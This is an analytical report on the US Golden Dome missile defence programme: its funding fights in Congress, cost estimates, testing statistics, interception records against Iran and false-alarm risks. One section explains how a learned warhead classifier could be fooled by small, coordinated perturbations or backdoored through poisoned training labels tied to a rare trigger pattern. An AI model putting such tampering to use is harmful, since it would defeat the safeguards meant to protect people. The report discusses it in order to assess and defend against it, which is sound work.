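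Two other organisations fund research that could end up in missile defence systems. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for early, risky work, such as its Glide Breaker studies of how an interceptor's thrusters behave in hypersonic airflow. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, set up in 2022, supplies data tools and AI software across the Pentagon. In July 2025 it gave four developers of large general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI and Google, contracts worth up to $200 million each. Neither organisation runs any step of the engagement described above, so even a precise total for "Pentagon AI" would be a poor measure of US spending on AI for missile defence.

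### Regular money and reconciliation money

Congress can pay for all this in two ways. The appropriations committees write the regular spending bills, which provide discretionary funding, and attach statements that tie the money to particular budget lines. A reconciliation bill provides mandatory funding, and the armed services committees write its defence provisions, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) explains.

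The 2025 reconciliation law provided $156.2 billion for defence, according to the Congressional Research Service. About $24 billion of that was for missile defence, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. Published totals for Golden Dome range from $23 billion to nearly $25 billion, perhaps because Congress did not issue a statement linking the law's provisions to budget lines.

Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting chief financial officer, defended the method in April 2026. He said the department had requested mandatory funding for one-time increases and wanted more flexibility over when to commit it. That makes sense for a prototype or a new factory, but less sense for a network of satellites that the Space Force would have to keep replacing.

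The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues against funding defence through reconciliation. When Congress misses its deadline for the yearly spending bills, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps regular programmes running at about their current level but does not renew reconciliation money. The committee also says that companies need steady yearly funding before they will invest in new production, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 law's defence money after almost a year. The committee has an interest in opposing reconciliation, which moves decisions to another committee, but its point about stopgaps does not depend on that interest.

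The administration requested 98% of Golden Dome's 2027 funding, $17.1 billion of $17.5 billion, through reconciliation, but put all of the MDA's research request in the regular budget. If Congress passes no reconciliation bill, the MDA can keep improving C2BMC and its classifiers, but the network meant to connect them to the other services' weapons would lose nearly all its planned funding. A long stopgap spending bill would still hold most of the MDA's research spending near the 2026 level.

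### What Congress has done for 2027

Republican leaders doubted the plan early. Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on defence spending, told a hearing in June it was "safe to conclude" that there would not be another reconciliation bill, according to isstracker.pl's *House appropriators back $55.5 billion Space Force budget, omit reconciliation funds*. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee, agreed. On 15 September, Senate majority leader John Thune indicated that the Golden Dome money was unlikely to come through.

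Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027, so Republicans would have only the last weeks of the old Congress to pass a party-line bill. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on McConnell's subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to decide on reconciliation, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense report.

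The two appropriations committees responded differently to the gap:

| Proposal for Golden Dome in 2027 | Regular funding | Reconciliation funding |
|---|---|---|
| Administration's request, April | $0.4 billion | $17.1 billion |
| House committee's bill, June | $0.4 billion | None |
| Senate committee's bill, November | About $9.8 billion | None |

The House committee put its $398 million into a new Golden Dome for America Fund and left out the rest, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate committee added $9.4 billion in regular funding, which brings Golden Dome to 56% of the administration's request. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Senate committee rejected the separate fund and would move the money into two existing budget lines.

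The Senate bill also provides $35.6 billion for air and missile defence more broadly. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $32 billion for additional interceptors, $812 million for two THAAD radars and an extra $170 million for Army air- and missile-defence software. The software increase is about 0.5% of the total, though other lines also pay for software. The senators clearly gave priority to the shortage of interceptors.

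By early December neither committee's bill had become law, and the government was running on a stopgap due to expire on 11 December. Officials gave conflicting accounts of what the stopgap meant for Golden Dome. On 16 November Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said she was "quite frankly not concerned" because the 2025 money was available and her office had already committed all of it. A week later the White House asked Congress to include $5 billion for Golden Dome in the next stopgap, warning that the programme would otherwise be "unable to continue production" (Smith, 2026, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*).

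Both statements can be true. If the office has committed all its money, companies can keep working under their current contracts, but it has none left for new ones. Holmes's figure is also consistent with the senators' 50%, which covered all the defence money in the 2025 law as of an earlier date.

The $5 billion is a yearly rate. Spread evenly over the 170 days from 1 October to 19 March, when the House's proposed new stopgap would end, it would provide:

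5 × (170 ÷ 365) = about $2.3 billion

The White House also asked for permission to commit the money as fast as the programme needs it, which could make more of the $5 billion available before March.

House appropriators published that stopgap on 8 December. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announces full-year funding only for Congress, military construction and veterans' affairs, so the main defence programmes would have to wait. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own stopgap the same day. Neither had passed, so the extra $5 billion was still a request.

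Also on 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the annual defence policy bill. It would authorise just under $400 million for Golden Dome, as the administration requested, according to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A policy bill sets rules and recommends amounts but does not provide money.

### Why one estimate is $185 billion and the other $1.2 trillion

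In March 2026 Guetlein put the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. Two months later the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The second figure is about 6.5 times the first, but it covers twice as long:

185 ÷ 10 = $18.5 billion a year

1,200 ÷ 20 = $60 billion a year

The two estimates still differ by a factor of about 3.2, and much of the gap probably comes from what each one covers. The CBO priced a comprehensive system able to carry out the whole executive order. Guetlein priced the design his office has chosen, and he has not disclosed how large a Russian or Chinese attack it should stop.

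The Pentagon plans to finish Golden Dome in 2035. A ten-year estimate made in 2026 ends about a year after that, so it leaves out nearly all the cost of running the completed system. A 20-year estimate also has to include replacing short-lived satellites several times.

Guetlein's $185 billion total also cannot include all American missile defence. Other missile defence would receive $68 billion under the request for 2027, and at that annual rate his total would last less than three years. Some of the $68 billion pays for defences overseas, but it also covers systems Golden Dome would use, such as GMD. His figure may be a reasonable estimate of the cost of what his office adds and still be far below the cost of the whole shield.

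Space-based interceptors are the hardest part of the cost estimates to reconcile. Even half of the CBO's earlier upper estimate for them, $542 billion over 20 years, is more than Guetlein's price for everything his office plans to build in ten years. He must be assuming far fewer interceptors or much cheaper ones, or putting off most of the purchases.

The White House earlier estimated the cost at $175 billion over three years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Guetlein's total is only $10 billion higher but covers more than three times as long.

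The CBO's number is therefore the better guide to what Trump's order would cost, though Guetlein's could be closer to the cost of what the Pentagon will try to buy. Outsiders cannot check Guetlein's figure without the design. David Mosher, who directs the CBO's national security analysis, said on 19 August that the Pentagon had refused his office's requests for briefings. That may since have changed, but the evidence is weak. *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post, reported in October that the programme office had briefed the CBO four months after the estimate appeared.

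### Whether one general should control it all

Guetlein is responsible for making the shield work but does not control most of its parts. If Congress had granted the whole 2027 request, his programme would have received about a fifth of the missile-defence money. In *The Golden Dome czar must get control of all US missile defense*, defence analyst Clare (2026) argues that no one is clearly in charge of defending the country against Russian and Chinese air and missile attack. Clare objects that the systems already proven in combat remain outside the Golden Dome office, and wants Guetlein to have authority over them.

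This argument is persuasive largely because the software in the Army's IBCS, the MDA's JTMC Bridge and Golden Dome's own network has to describe the same missile in compatible ways. If the Army changed how IBCS reports the uncertainty of a track, the Golden Dome network might treat a poor track as more accurate than it is and waste interceptors on it. Guetlein could ask the Army to reverse the change, but if it refused, he would have to take the dispute to the deputy secretary. If he controlled the Army programme, he could settle it himself.

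There are good reasons not to go as far as Clare proposes. Patriot and THAAD batteries also protect American troops and allies abroad. An officer judged on homeland defence would have an incentive to keep interceptors and engineers at home, even when a commander in the Middle East needed them more. The Army would still have to train the crews and maintain the batteries, so moving the budgets would separate the person who pays for an upgrade from the people who have to use it.

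Putting programmes under one office does not guarantee results either. The Pentagon gathered its missile-defence projects into a single organisation in 1984, and in 2002 Rumsfeld freed the MDA from much of the usual process for setting requirements and buying equipment. This central control made it easier to move fast but also to buy too soon, and the agency delivered GMD interceptors with a new kill vehicle before that vehicle had succeeded in a flight test. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the cost of confirming that the vehicle worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion.

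A narrower change would deal with much of the software problem. The deputy secretary could let Guetlein set the data formats and tests for every system that joins the network, and block upgrades that fail them, while the services kept their budgets and crews. But Guetlein would need some control over funds to stop the Army from spending its money on something else. The Senate committee's bill would instead abolish the separate Golden Dome budget lines.

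### Secrecy and the demands from Congress

In 2025 the Pentagon forbade officials to discuss Golden Dome. By August 2026 Guetlein was publicly appealing for support, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*. He acknowledged that the way the Pentagon funded the programme was a main cause of the trouble. Secrecy had probably made his appeal harder, because he was asking members of Congress to rescue a programme whose design few of them could explain to voters. The headline of Defense Daily's *Fischer Says Golden Dome Boosters Need To Increase Capitol Hill Support* points to the same problem. Senator Deb Fischer, a Republican, wanted the programme's supporters to give Congress more information and warned them not to count on reconciliation.

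Appropriators complained in January that "insufficient budgetary information" prevented them from overseeing the 2025 money. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that they gave the Pentagon 60 days to submit a spending plan for fiscal 2025 to 2027 and ordered a separate budget justification book for Golden Dome. They also wanted the system's architecture and regular updates, according to MeriTalk.

These are reasonable demands, because it was hard to tell which programmes belonged to Golden Dome. The 2026 spending documents listed dozens of missile-defence lines worth about $36 billion but seldom used the name. Bloomberg Government's *Golden Dome Funds Hide in Fiscal 2026 Missile Defense Line Items* (2026) suggests that the Pentagon was applying the label to work it had already planned. If so, officials could make Golden Dome look larger or cheaper by changing which existing programmes they counted.

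An expert quoted in Federal News Network's *Golden Dome got $23 billion* (2026) partly blames Congress's decision to use reconciliation for the missing information. Lawmakers approved the money and asked for the plan six months later, when they had lost their best means of insisting on it.

The 2027 bills would restore some of that leverage. Senate appropriators want an independent cost estimate within 90 days of their bill becoming law, and an updated estimate from Guetlein with the 2028 budget. The defence policy bill would require an independent estimate of the lifetime cost of space-based interceptors. It would also bar the Pentagon from awarding a full-rate production contract until the armed services committees have received certain information. This restriction is stronger than another briefing requirement because the Pentagon can ignore a reporting deadline and keep spending, but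 it could not legally sign the production contract without providing that information.

In February 2025 the GAO recommended that the SDA demonstrate the laser links between its satellites before investing in later batches, and the Pentagon agreed. The links are supposed to carry missile tracks across the network. If they don't work well enough, the Space Force could have dozens of working cameras in orbit but no fast way to get their data to an interceptor.

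## Whether such a system can be shown to work

Directly testing a national missile shield would take a nuclear attack, whereas the Space Development Agency can test a laser link by sending data across it. The Pentagon therefore has to infer how the shield would perform from tests of its parts, simulations and smaller wars.

### One interceptor, one classifier and the whole system

An interceptor's reliability is its chance of hitting when it has a good track of the right object. A classifier's reliability has two measures, its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. The reliability of the whole system is the chance that it stops a warhead, which requires every step to work. GMD alone uses seven types of sensor, and its parts span 15 time zones, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*.

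Take a system whose sensors track a warhead 99% of the time, whose classifier flags it 95% of the time and whose network delivers the order to fire 98% of the time. Two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of hitting, then have a 91% chance of stopping it:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.91 = 0.84

Firing four interceptors raises the result to 91%. No number of interceptors can raise it above 92%, because the earlier steps fail 8% of the time.

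Planners hope to make up for such failures with layers. If 100 warheads meet three layers that each stop 80%, the average number that get through is:

100 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8

This holds only if the layers fail independently. Now add a 5% chance of a software fault that disables all three at once:

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.8

The average is misleading because the defence works as planned in 19 attacks out of 20 and lets all 100 warheads through in the other. A fourth layer that shares the fault would only lower the average to about 5.2 warheads, while cutting the chance of the fault from 5% to 1% would lower it to 1.8.

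Defence layers could plausibly share faults because C2BMC passes tracks to several weapon systems, and one badly fused track could misdirect all of them. Layers can also share hardware that an enemy can hit. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* that Iran had struck radars and satellite communications at American bases in five Gulf countries.

Writing separate software for each layer would help, but probably less than expected. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same small program, which decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

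### What a run of successes can prove

Suppose a system passes 20 tests without a failure. To find the highest failure rate p that is still believable at 95% confidence, set the chance of 20 straight successes to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 14%

Twenty successful tests in a row are compatible with a system that fails one time in seven. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 successful tests in a row, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299. These figures hold only if the tests resemble a real attack and nobody changes the software between them.

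GMD interceptors hit the target in 12 of 20 attempts between 1999 and 2023, excluding a 2007 test in which the target itself failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance could be from about 36% to 81%. The last four attempts all succeeded, which suggests improvement, but four successes only rule out failure rates above 53%.

The test conditions were also easier than those of a real attack. Only the tests in 2017 and 2019 used ICBM-class targets. The most recent test, in December 2023, was against an intermediate-range missile. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, its purpose was to try an interceptor that can engage closer targets by flying with only two of its three booster stages, and a forward-based radar and the floating X-band radar both helped. A week after the 2017 test, which involved one target, the Pentagon said in a memo that GMD could defend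 against multiple missiles with basic countermeasures, ExecutiveGov reported.

Firing several interceptors at each warhead seems to solve the problem. If each hits 60% of the time and they fail independently, four of them stop a warhead 97% of the time. But the same 60% could arise differently. Suppose a flaw common to all the interceptors makes every one of them miss in a quarter of attacks, and otherwise each hits 80% of the time:

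single shot: 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60

four shots: 0.75 × (1 − 0.2⁴) = 0.75

Tests with one interceptor cannot distinguish these two cases, and only the 2019 test fired two at the same target. Several interceptors could fail for the same reason. A December 2010 test failed when vibration upset the kill vehicle's guidance unit, and other vehicles of that model had the same design.

### Parnas and the Eastport group

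In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist who had long advised the US Navy, argued that no practical amount of testing could make missile defence software trustworthy. He had joined a panel on computing for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative but soon resigned, and he published his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

His argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twenty, it will hold fifteen, so engineers only need to test a few loads. But a slightly different input can send a program down a path that no test has reached, and a large program has far too many paths for anyone to test or analyse them all. Programmers make such a program dependable by letting people use it and fixing the faults they find. This would not work for a missile shield, because nobody would know the enemy's decoys and tactics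 beforehand, parts of the network would be under attack, and the battle would end before anyone could correct a fault.

Six years later, a much simpler system failed in the way Parnas feared. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery there counted time in tenths of a second, which its computer could not store exactly. Each tick added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds, and the battery had been running for 100 hours:

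3,600,000 ticks × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than 500 m in that time, so the software looked for it in the wrong place. Israeli crews had reported the drift two weeks earlier. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, replied in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the designers chose the right architecture. The group agreed that the tightly coordinated designs then on offer were a mistake. It proposed battle stations that would act mostly on their own and share little information. Engineers could test a few stations realistically and extrapolate to hundreds, because each would behave much the same however many others there were. The stations would waste some shots, for example when two of them picked the same missile.

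Parnas objected that the stations would still need each other's data to track missiles and discriminate. He had a point, since a single satellite cannot measure distance. Identical stations would also share the same faults, so testing a few would not show that the others would fail independently. The Eastport proposal is more convincing as a way to limit damage from a local failure than as a way to prove that the whole shield works.

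Lieutenant General Gibson, Golden Dome's vice director, said the architecture is "absolutely based on disaggregation", DefenseScoop reported. But the programme's first job is to connect systems that now operate largely separately, which gives a fault more ways to spread.

### What has changed since 1985

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program against a written specification, has become much more practical. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for the core of an operating system, seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of code. AI is making proofs quicker to write. Engineers could prove that the assignment software never sends one interceptor to two targets, or that it always returns a result within a second.

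A proof might also have caught the Patriot clock error, but only if the specification had required accurate time after 100 hours. The designers had expected crews to move the battery often and run it for a few hours at a time. Parnas objected to verification in 1985 because the specification depends on guesses about the war. A proof that the code meets its specification cannot show whether those guesses, such as what a Russian decoy looks like, are right.

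Machine learning avoids part of the specification problem, because engineers can supply examples of warheads instead of a complete description. It makes other parts worse, because nobody can check a large network by reading its rules. Researchers have proved properties of small networks, such as those for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system, but nobody knows how to write down "recognises every warhead" as a property to be proved.

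A computer can simulate a million engagements overnight, enough to find failures that 20 test flights would miss. But the simulated decoys and sensors may be wrong in the same way every time, and running more simulations makes the results more precise without correcting that error. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible" and calls for continual checks of simulations against physical tests.

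### What the test office found

The MDA lacks the simulation it would need most, a detailed digital model of the whole missile defence system. It was developing one but removed the funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. By 2024 independent reviewers had approved more than 90% of the models of weapons and sensors used in ground tests, but not the newer models of enemy missiles or of the debris left by an intercept. Debris matters because a second interceptor has to find its target among the fragments from the first.

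DOT&E also found that the MDA often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability, in conditions much less confusing than a battle. In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the MDA's test plan for lack of resources. Congress has since funded a replacement for one of the two ageing ships that collect test data, and part of the replacement for the other.

There is also little test evidence for individual weapons. The Standard Missile-3 meets its reliability targets, but it has been fired too few times for statistical confidence. THAAD last launched an interceptor in a flight test in fiscal 2019, and the next such test is due in 2027. The MDA has kept changing THAAD's software in the meantime, partly in response to combat, and DOT&E wants proper operational tests of the changes.

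A cyber-attack is an obvious possible cause of a shared fault, and the MDA has never rigorously tested the whole system against one under realistic conditions. Delays and unavailable equipment have repeatedly cut such tests short. The agency also declared some components untestable in their current form.

The test office is observing fewer tests in person. Its staff observed 13 of the 33 test events it listed for fiscal 2024 but only five of the 22 for fiscal 2025, and they were not at the Alaska radar's test against an ICBM-like target. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered the office to cut civilian staff and drop functions the law does not require, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). That order cannot explain the whole decline, because the office had observed only three of the 14 fiscal 2025 events held before it. Its analysts can still study the data afterwards if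 they get it, but the Army has not given them its data on Patriot's performance in Ukraine.

### The combat record against Iran

In combat, unlike in tests, the enemy chooses the targets and the time. Collins told Congress that Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles in April 2024 and more than 200 that October. Iran attacked again in June 2025 and in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Collins said in April 2026 that the defence network was performing "exactly as intended".

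The published interception rates are high but hard to compare. In a hypothetical attack of 100 missiles, ten break up by themselves, the defender ignores ten heading for empty desert, and interceptors stop 72 of the other 80. The defender could report a rate of 90% (72 ÷ 80) or 72% (72 ÷ 100), or say that 92% of the missiles did no damage. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* tries to estimate how many of Iran's missiles failed by themselves in October 2024, because counting such failures as intercepts inflates the interception rate.

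A companion post, Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors*, estimates that 30 Israeli and American interceptors stopped at most 15 missiles in midcourse that night, a success rate of up to 50% per interceptor fired. If the defenders stopped 15 and had fired two interceptors at each, they stopped every missile they aimed at, and a single interceptor's chance of a hit could be anything from about 57% upwards. The Spectator put the chance of a hit at 85% to 90% for one Israeli interceptor and over 97% for two. The figure for two assumes that they miss independently.

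The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* gives an interception rate of 86% for ballistic missiles in June 2025. *Cost Estimates During the U.S. Israel Iran War* (2025), from JINSA, an American institute that supports close military ties with Israel, counts 574 missiles and about 57 hits on populated areas. The two reports are consistent if about 23 more missiles got through and landed outside those areas.

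An Israeli intelligence official told NBC News that interceptors had stopped about 65% of Iran's missiles in one 24-hour period, down from nearly 90% the day before, according to EurAsian Times' *From 90% To 65%*. Daily figures fluctuate, since one extra hit among 20 missiles changes the rate by five points. Still, Israel Hayom's *Did Iran find a way to overcome Israel's missile shield* (2025) reports that more missiles got through later in the war, as Iran changed its tactics and used manoeuvring warheads.

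Lappin's *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* reported that in March 2026 the Israeli military claimed to have intercepted 92% of more than 400 missiles. Cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs at high altitude, complicate the count. An analyst quoted in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles* listed nine hits by single warheads and 30 cases of cluster warheads by 27 March. Out of 400 missiles, the interception rate is 98% if only the nine hits count as failures and 90% if all 39 cases do.

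Some Gulf states reported stopping 80% to 90% of the drones and missiles fired at them. Park notes in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that the United States had not verified these figures and that they may include American intercepts. Kuwaiti defences also shot down three American F-15Es on 1 March.

### Interceptors spent

A high interception rate can result from firing many interceptors. In June 2025 the United States reportedly used more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 Standard Missile-3s, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. According to estimates in Small Wars Journal (2026), in the first 39 days of the 2026 war the United States used between 1,060 and 1,430 of its 2,330 most modern Patriot interceptors, which cost $3.9 million each and take about three and a half years to deliver.

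By late July the Patriot stock was down by some 65%, according to a think-tank estimate in ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). That would leave about 815 interceptors, which agrees with the "under 1,000" in Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. The THAAD estimates are less consistent. Park puts the remaining stock at about 250. If up to 80% had been used, as Payne Institute's *US Burned Through Up to 80% of THAAD Missiles in Iran War* (2026) reports, the original stock would have been as high as 1,250, which is hard to believe for a weapon already in short supply.

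Park warns that shortages may force defenders to take more risks. Firing one interceptor at each missile instead of two lets more missiles through, even if the interceptor and its software are unchanged. In July, *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) described Iran mixing drones with advanced ballistic missiles as American stocks ran low. *Iran is evading U.S. defenses to kill and wound American soldiers* (CBS News, 2026) cited a retired Jordanian general who thought Iran was improving its techniques. Park still judged the defence largely successful because the attacks, though they had damaged bases and caused casualties, had not reduced American and allied operations. According to *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (Watkins, 2026), by September the Pentagon faced critical shortages unless it restocked quickly.

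### From Iran to Russia and China

These battles answer part of Parnas's objection, because crews used the regional defences repeatedly against a real enemy and engineers corrected the software between attacks. If the 92% is accurate, then with a sample of 400 missiles the true rate is probably between about 89% and 95%, a much narrower range than GMD's. The result is most relevant to similar attacks, such as conventional Chinese missiles fired at American bases in the western Pacific, though China could fire more of them and try harder to blind the radars.

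The fighting with Iran is much weaker evidence of how well the United States could defend itself against an ICBM attack. GMD took no part in it. Iran's missiles were slower than ICBMs, carried conventional explosives and did not release the cloud of decoys that an ICBM can release in space. The United States and Israel were also bombing the launchers. Israel claimed to have disabled 70% of them by the sixteenth day, and Iran's launches fell sharply after the first four days. The United States could not count on doing the same to Russia's or China's nuclear forces.

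The standard of success also differs between conventional and nuclear attacks. A defence that stops 92% of conventional missiles can keep a country functioning, but the same rate against 100 nuclear warheads would let eight through.

### Failures particular to learned software

A learned classifier can fail without any error in its code. The simplest cause is an unfamiliar input. A program trained to sort objects into warheads, boosters and debris produces three probabilities that add up to 100%, even when the object is none of these. A program trained before Iran used cluster warheads might assign a high probability that the falling bombs are debris. Engineers can add a check that flags objects unlike the training data, but they have to choose how different an object must be before it is flagged, and an unusual warhead may still look enough like ordinary debris to pass.

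An enemy can also deceive the program deliberately. Picture a classifier that adds up 1,000 measurements, some counting towards "warhead" and some against. Random errors of 0.01 in each mostly cancel, and shift the total by about 0.3. An attacker who knows which way each measurement counts can push all of them in the useful direction:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

The change to each measurement is no bigger than the noise, but the total moves about 30 times as far. An attacker would have to make these changes through the shape, coating and motion of a real object, which is much cruder than editing numbers in a computer. But an attacker with a stolen copy of the classifier could practise in private until something worked.

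Corrupted data is harder to detect. Someone with access to the training examples could label as debris every object that flickers in a certain rare pattern. The trained classifier would behave normally in tests without that pattern but would classify a warhead that had it as debris. If the pattern appeared by chance in one test in a million, testers would need to run about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

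*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, reports that the defence policy law for 2026 required the Pentagon to write a policy covering model tampering, model theft and attacks through suppliers. Pentagon rules also require test data that are independent of the contractor's training data. Testing on independent data would expose a classifier that had only memorised its training examples, but not a mistake common to both data sets, such as the same wrong assumption about a decoy.

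Courtney found no joint standard for how much evidence an AI system needs. Each service sets its own thresholds and need not accept another's results, which is awkward for a missile shield that shares data across all of them. Defense Secretary Hegseth has also pressed for speed, writing in a January 2026 memo on military AI in general that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

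### What quarterly tests could detect

The MDA's answer is its High Frequency Test Strategy, which Collins described to Congress in April 2026. It combines flight, ground and cyber tests, involves the crews who would use the system, and offers an opportunity to test at least once a quarter. How much this would reveal depends on how often a fault shows itself:

| Share of engagements in which the fault appears | Chance of seeing it in 4 tests (one year) | Chance of seeing it in 20 tests (five years) |
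|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 88% |
| 1% | 4% | 18% |

Quarterly tests are therefore useful for catching blunders, such as two services using different clock formats, soon after a software change, but they are a poor way to find rare faults. The five-year column is also optimistic because it assumes the software stays the same, while the strategy is partly meant to test frequent updates. Retraining a classifier on new examples can worsen its performance on old ones, so an earlier version's successes are weaker evidence that the current one works.

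Flying ten targets in each test would raise the chance of catching, within a year, a fault that occurs in 10% of engagements to about 98%, if the ten engagements were independent. Targets launched together on the same range, in the same weather and with the same decoys would provide less information than independent ones. The range is another constraint. DOT&E reports gaps in the Pentagon's ability to test long-distance engagements that link many sensors and weapons.

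Gibson said of Golden Dome's tests that "we want to learn where failure is". That is the right aim, but managers of a programme short of money have a strong incentive to show Congress successes. An independent team could reduce that problem by choosing the decoys and the timing without telling the developers.

The MDA could also get much more out of data it already has. It could test every new version of its software on recordings from Israel, the Red Sea and earlier flight tests, and reject any version that did worse than the last. It could also run a new classifier alongside the old one on operational radars, without control of weapons, and count its false alarms on thousands of satellites and pieces of debris. Within months, this would give a good measure of the false-alarm rate on ordinary objects. The agency would still have to estimate the detection rate from targets it had built itself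 and whatever it could record of foreign missile tests.

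## False alarms and escalation in a crisis

A false alarm in a test gives engineers a fault to fix, but in a crisis between nuclear powers, a false alarm could lead one side to take a step that the other answers with a bigger one. Any such increase in the violence or scope of a conflict is called escalation, whether or not anyone intended it.

An automated missile defence could contribute to escalation in three ways. A false warning could convince leaders that an attack had begun and prompt them to retaliate. An interceptor could destroy something harmless, such as a rocket carrying a satellite, and the rocket's owner could take that as an act of war. An enemy could attack the defence's satellites and radars early in a conventional war, and the United States could mistake that for the start of a nuclear one.

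### Interceptors and nuclear missiles

Firing an interceptor at a target that doesn't exist wastes the interceptor and usually hurts nobody. A GMD kill vehicle carries no explosive, so if there is nothing to hit, it falls back and burns up in the atmosphere. A nuclear missile fired in response to the same false warning would destroy a real target, and nobody could call it back. No public plan for Golden Dome lets software order a nuclear strike.

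The two decisions still depend on much of the same data. Infrared satellites alert the interceptors and also warn the president of a nuclear attack. Early-warning radars provide that warning too, and they help track missiles for GMD. One bad track could therefore reach a fire-control computer and the president's advisers at the same time.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose warning software screens 10 million events, such as fires, sunlit clouds and satellite launches, and one of them is a real attack. The software never misses an attack and misreads only one harmless event in 100,000. It would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one:

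1 ÷ (1 + 100) = about 1%

A 1% chance of attack can justify firing an interceptor but not retaliating. In the earlier example, a 0.1% chance that a track was a warhead was enough to justify firing. By the same formula, retaliation would require at least 50% confidence that the attack was real if a mistaken nuclear strike did as much harm as prompt retaliation could prevent. Prompt retaliation probably prevents much less harm than a mistaken strike would cause, so the threshold should be higher.

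A second sensor with the same error rate would reduce false alarms to one for every 1,000 real attacks if its errors were independent of the first sensor's. But if whatever caused a false alarm in the first sensor also caused one in the second 10% of the time, there would be ten false alarms for every real attack, and only 9% of alarms would be real.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If war were close and one event in 100,000 were a real attack, half the alarms would be real, even though the sensors and software had not changed. Software can take this into account only if somebody gives it a probability of war, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate one.

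The best public count is in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors. They held another 147, about two a week, to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. Four times they went on to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior officers. They never called the third and highest kind, which would have included the president.

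Each of those four conferences had a different cause. One was called after a radar mistook an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit for a missile launch, and another after test data got into the live system. The third followed a Soviet training exercise in which four submarine missiles were fired and the estimate of where one of them might land was unusual. The fourth was caused by a faulty computer chip.

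### The warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, test data appeared on displays at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which warns the United States and Canada of attack. The data showed a large Soviet raid, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a memo that Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at other command posts had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no such attack. They dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, but by then ten fighters were taking off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without him.

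Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews increased their readiness. According to documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. If that timing and Brown's are both right, NORAD still thought the attack was real after the Pentagon had dismissed it.

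On 3 June 1980 a 46-cent chip began putting the digit 2 into NORAD messages that should have reported zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern and command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD could not check what it was sending because it had no display of its outgoing messages.

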